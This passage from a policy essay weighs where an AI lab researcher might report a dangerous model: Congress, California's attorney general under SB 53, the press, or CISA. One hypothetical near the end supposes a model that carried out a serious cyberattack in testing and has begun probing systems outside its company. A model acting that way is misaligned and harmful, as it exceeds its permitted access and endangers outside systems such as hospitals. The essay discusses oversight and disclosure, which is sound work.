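That may change on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses and gain the power to issue subpoenas, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). A committee can investigate lawful conduct because it may want to change the law, so it is a useful place to take a disclosure when a company has hidden something without breaking a rule. Republicans have used this power too. At a December hearing on Nvidia chips diverted to China, the Senate Banking Committee approved a subpoena for the commerce secretary in case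 he failed to appear, according to WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

An office with the power to act on a disclosure may not use it. Harry Markopolos first gave the SEC evidence against Bernard Madoff in 2000, but the fraud continued until it collapsed in 2008. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency had received more than enough information to justify a thorough investigation. When a regulator ignores a confidential report, nobody else knows to ask about it.

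The researcher in the capability case should choose whom to tell based on what the company did wrong. Suppose the company assessed the risk of using the model internally, found that the model could carry out a serious cyberattack, and never sent California the required summary. The attorney general is then clearly a better recipient than a newspaper. He can investigate a violation of state law and sue, and the researcher can explain the test to him without telling criminals how the attack works. A newspaper could not get the assessment unless somebody leaked it.

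Suppose the company sent the summary on time and followed its framework, which is vague enough to allow staff to use the model every day. SB 53 still protects the researcher if he reports a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, but the attorney general may have no violation to sue over. No American agency appears to have a power designed to halt a dangerous model. On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to create one. Under the draft bill Anthropic had circulated, the commerce secretary would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and any order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin points out that this leaves everything to one official.

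In that situation, publication may do more than a confidential report. The researcher could tell a journalist, without handing over the logs, that his colleagues use a model every day even though it carried out a serious cyberattack in a test. Readers might dismiss the claim as hype, and he would probably be breaking his confidentiality agreement, with little legal protection. But his colleagues could confirm the claim, and legislators would learn that the law had a gap. He could reduce the risk by going to the board and the attorney general first and setting a date to reconsider going public.

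If the danger is only days away, both routes may be too slow. Suppose the test revealed a flaw in software that hospitals use, and the model has started to probe systems outside the company. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can warn the hospitals and help them fix the flaw without first proving that the developer broke a law. Publishing the flaw would also warn the hospitals, but it would tell attackers about it before the hospitals had time to fix it.
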